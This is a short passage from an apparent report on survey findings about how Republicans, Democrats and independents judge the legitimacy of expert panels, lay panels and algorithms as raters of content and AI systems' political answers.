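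The parties differed mainly over experts. Republicans considered experts less legitimate than Democrats did, though still more legitimate than a basic lay panel. Between the best lay panel and the best expert panel, Republicans preferred the lay panel, Democrats preferred the experts, and independents rated the two about equally. Republicans generally valued knowledge in lay panel members, so their doubts about experts probably concern bias more than competence.

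Nobody in the survey saw a real decision, and a panel that people consider legitimate may still be wrong. The survey also covered social media posts, where the people affected can see that someone has judged them. Users of an AI system rarely learn that a panel rated its answers, let alone who was on it. The low score for algorithms in the 2023 survey suggests that companies that grade political answers with their own AI models could struggle to convince users who dislike the result.
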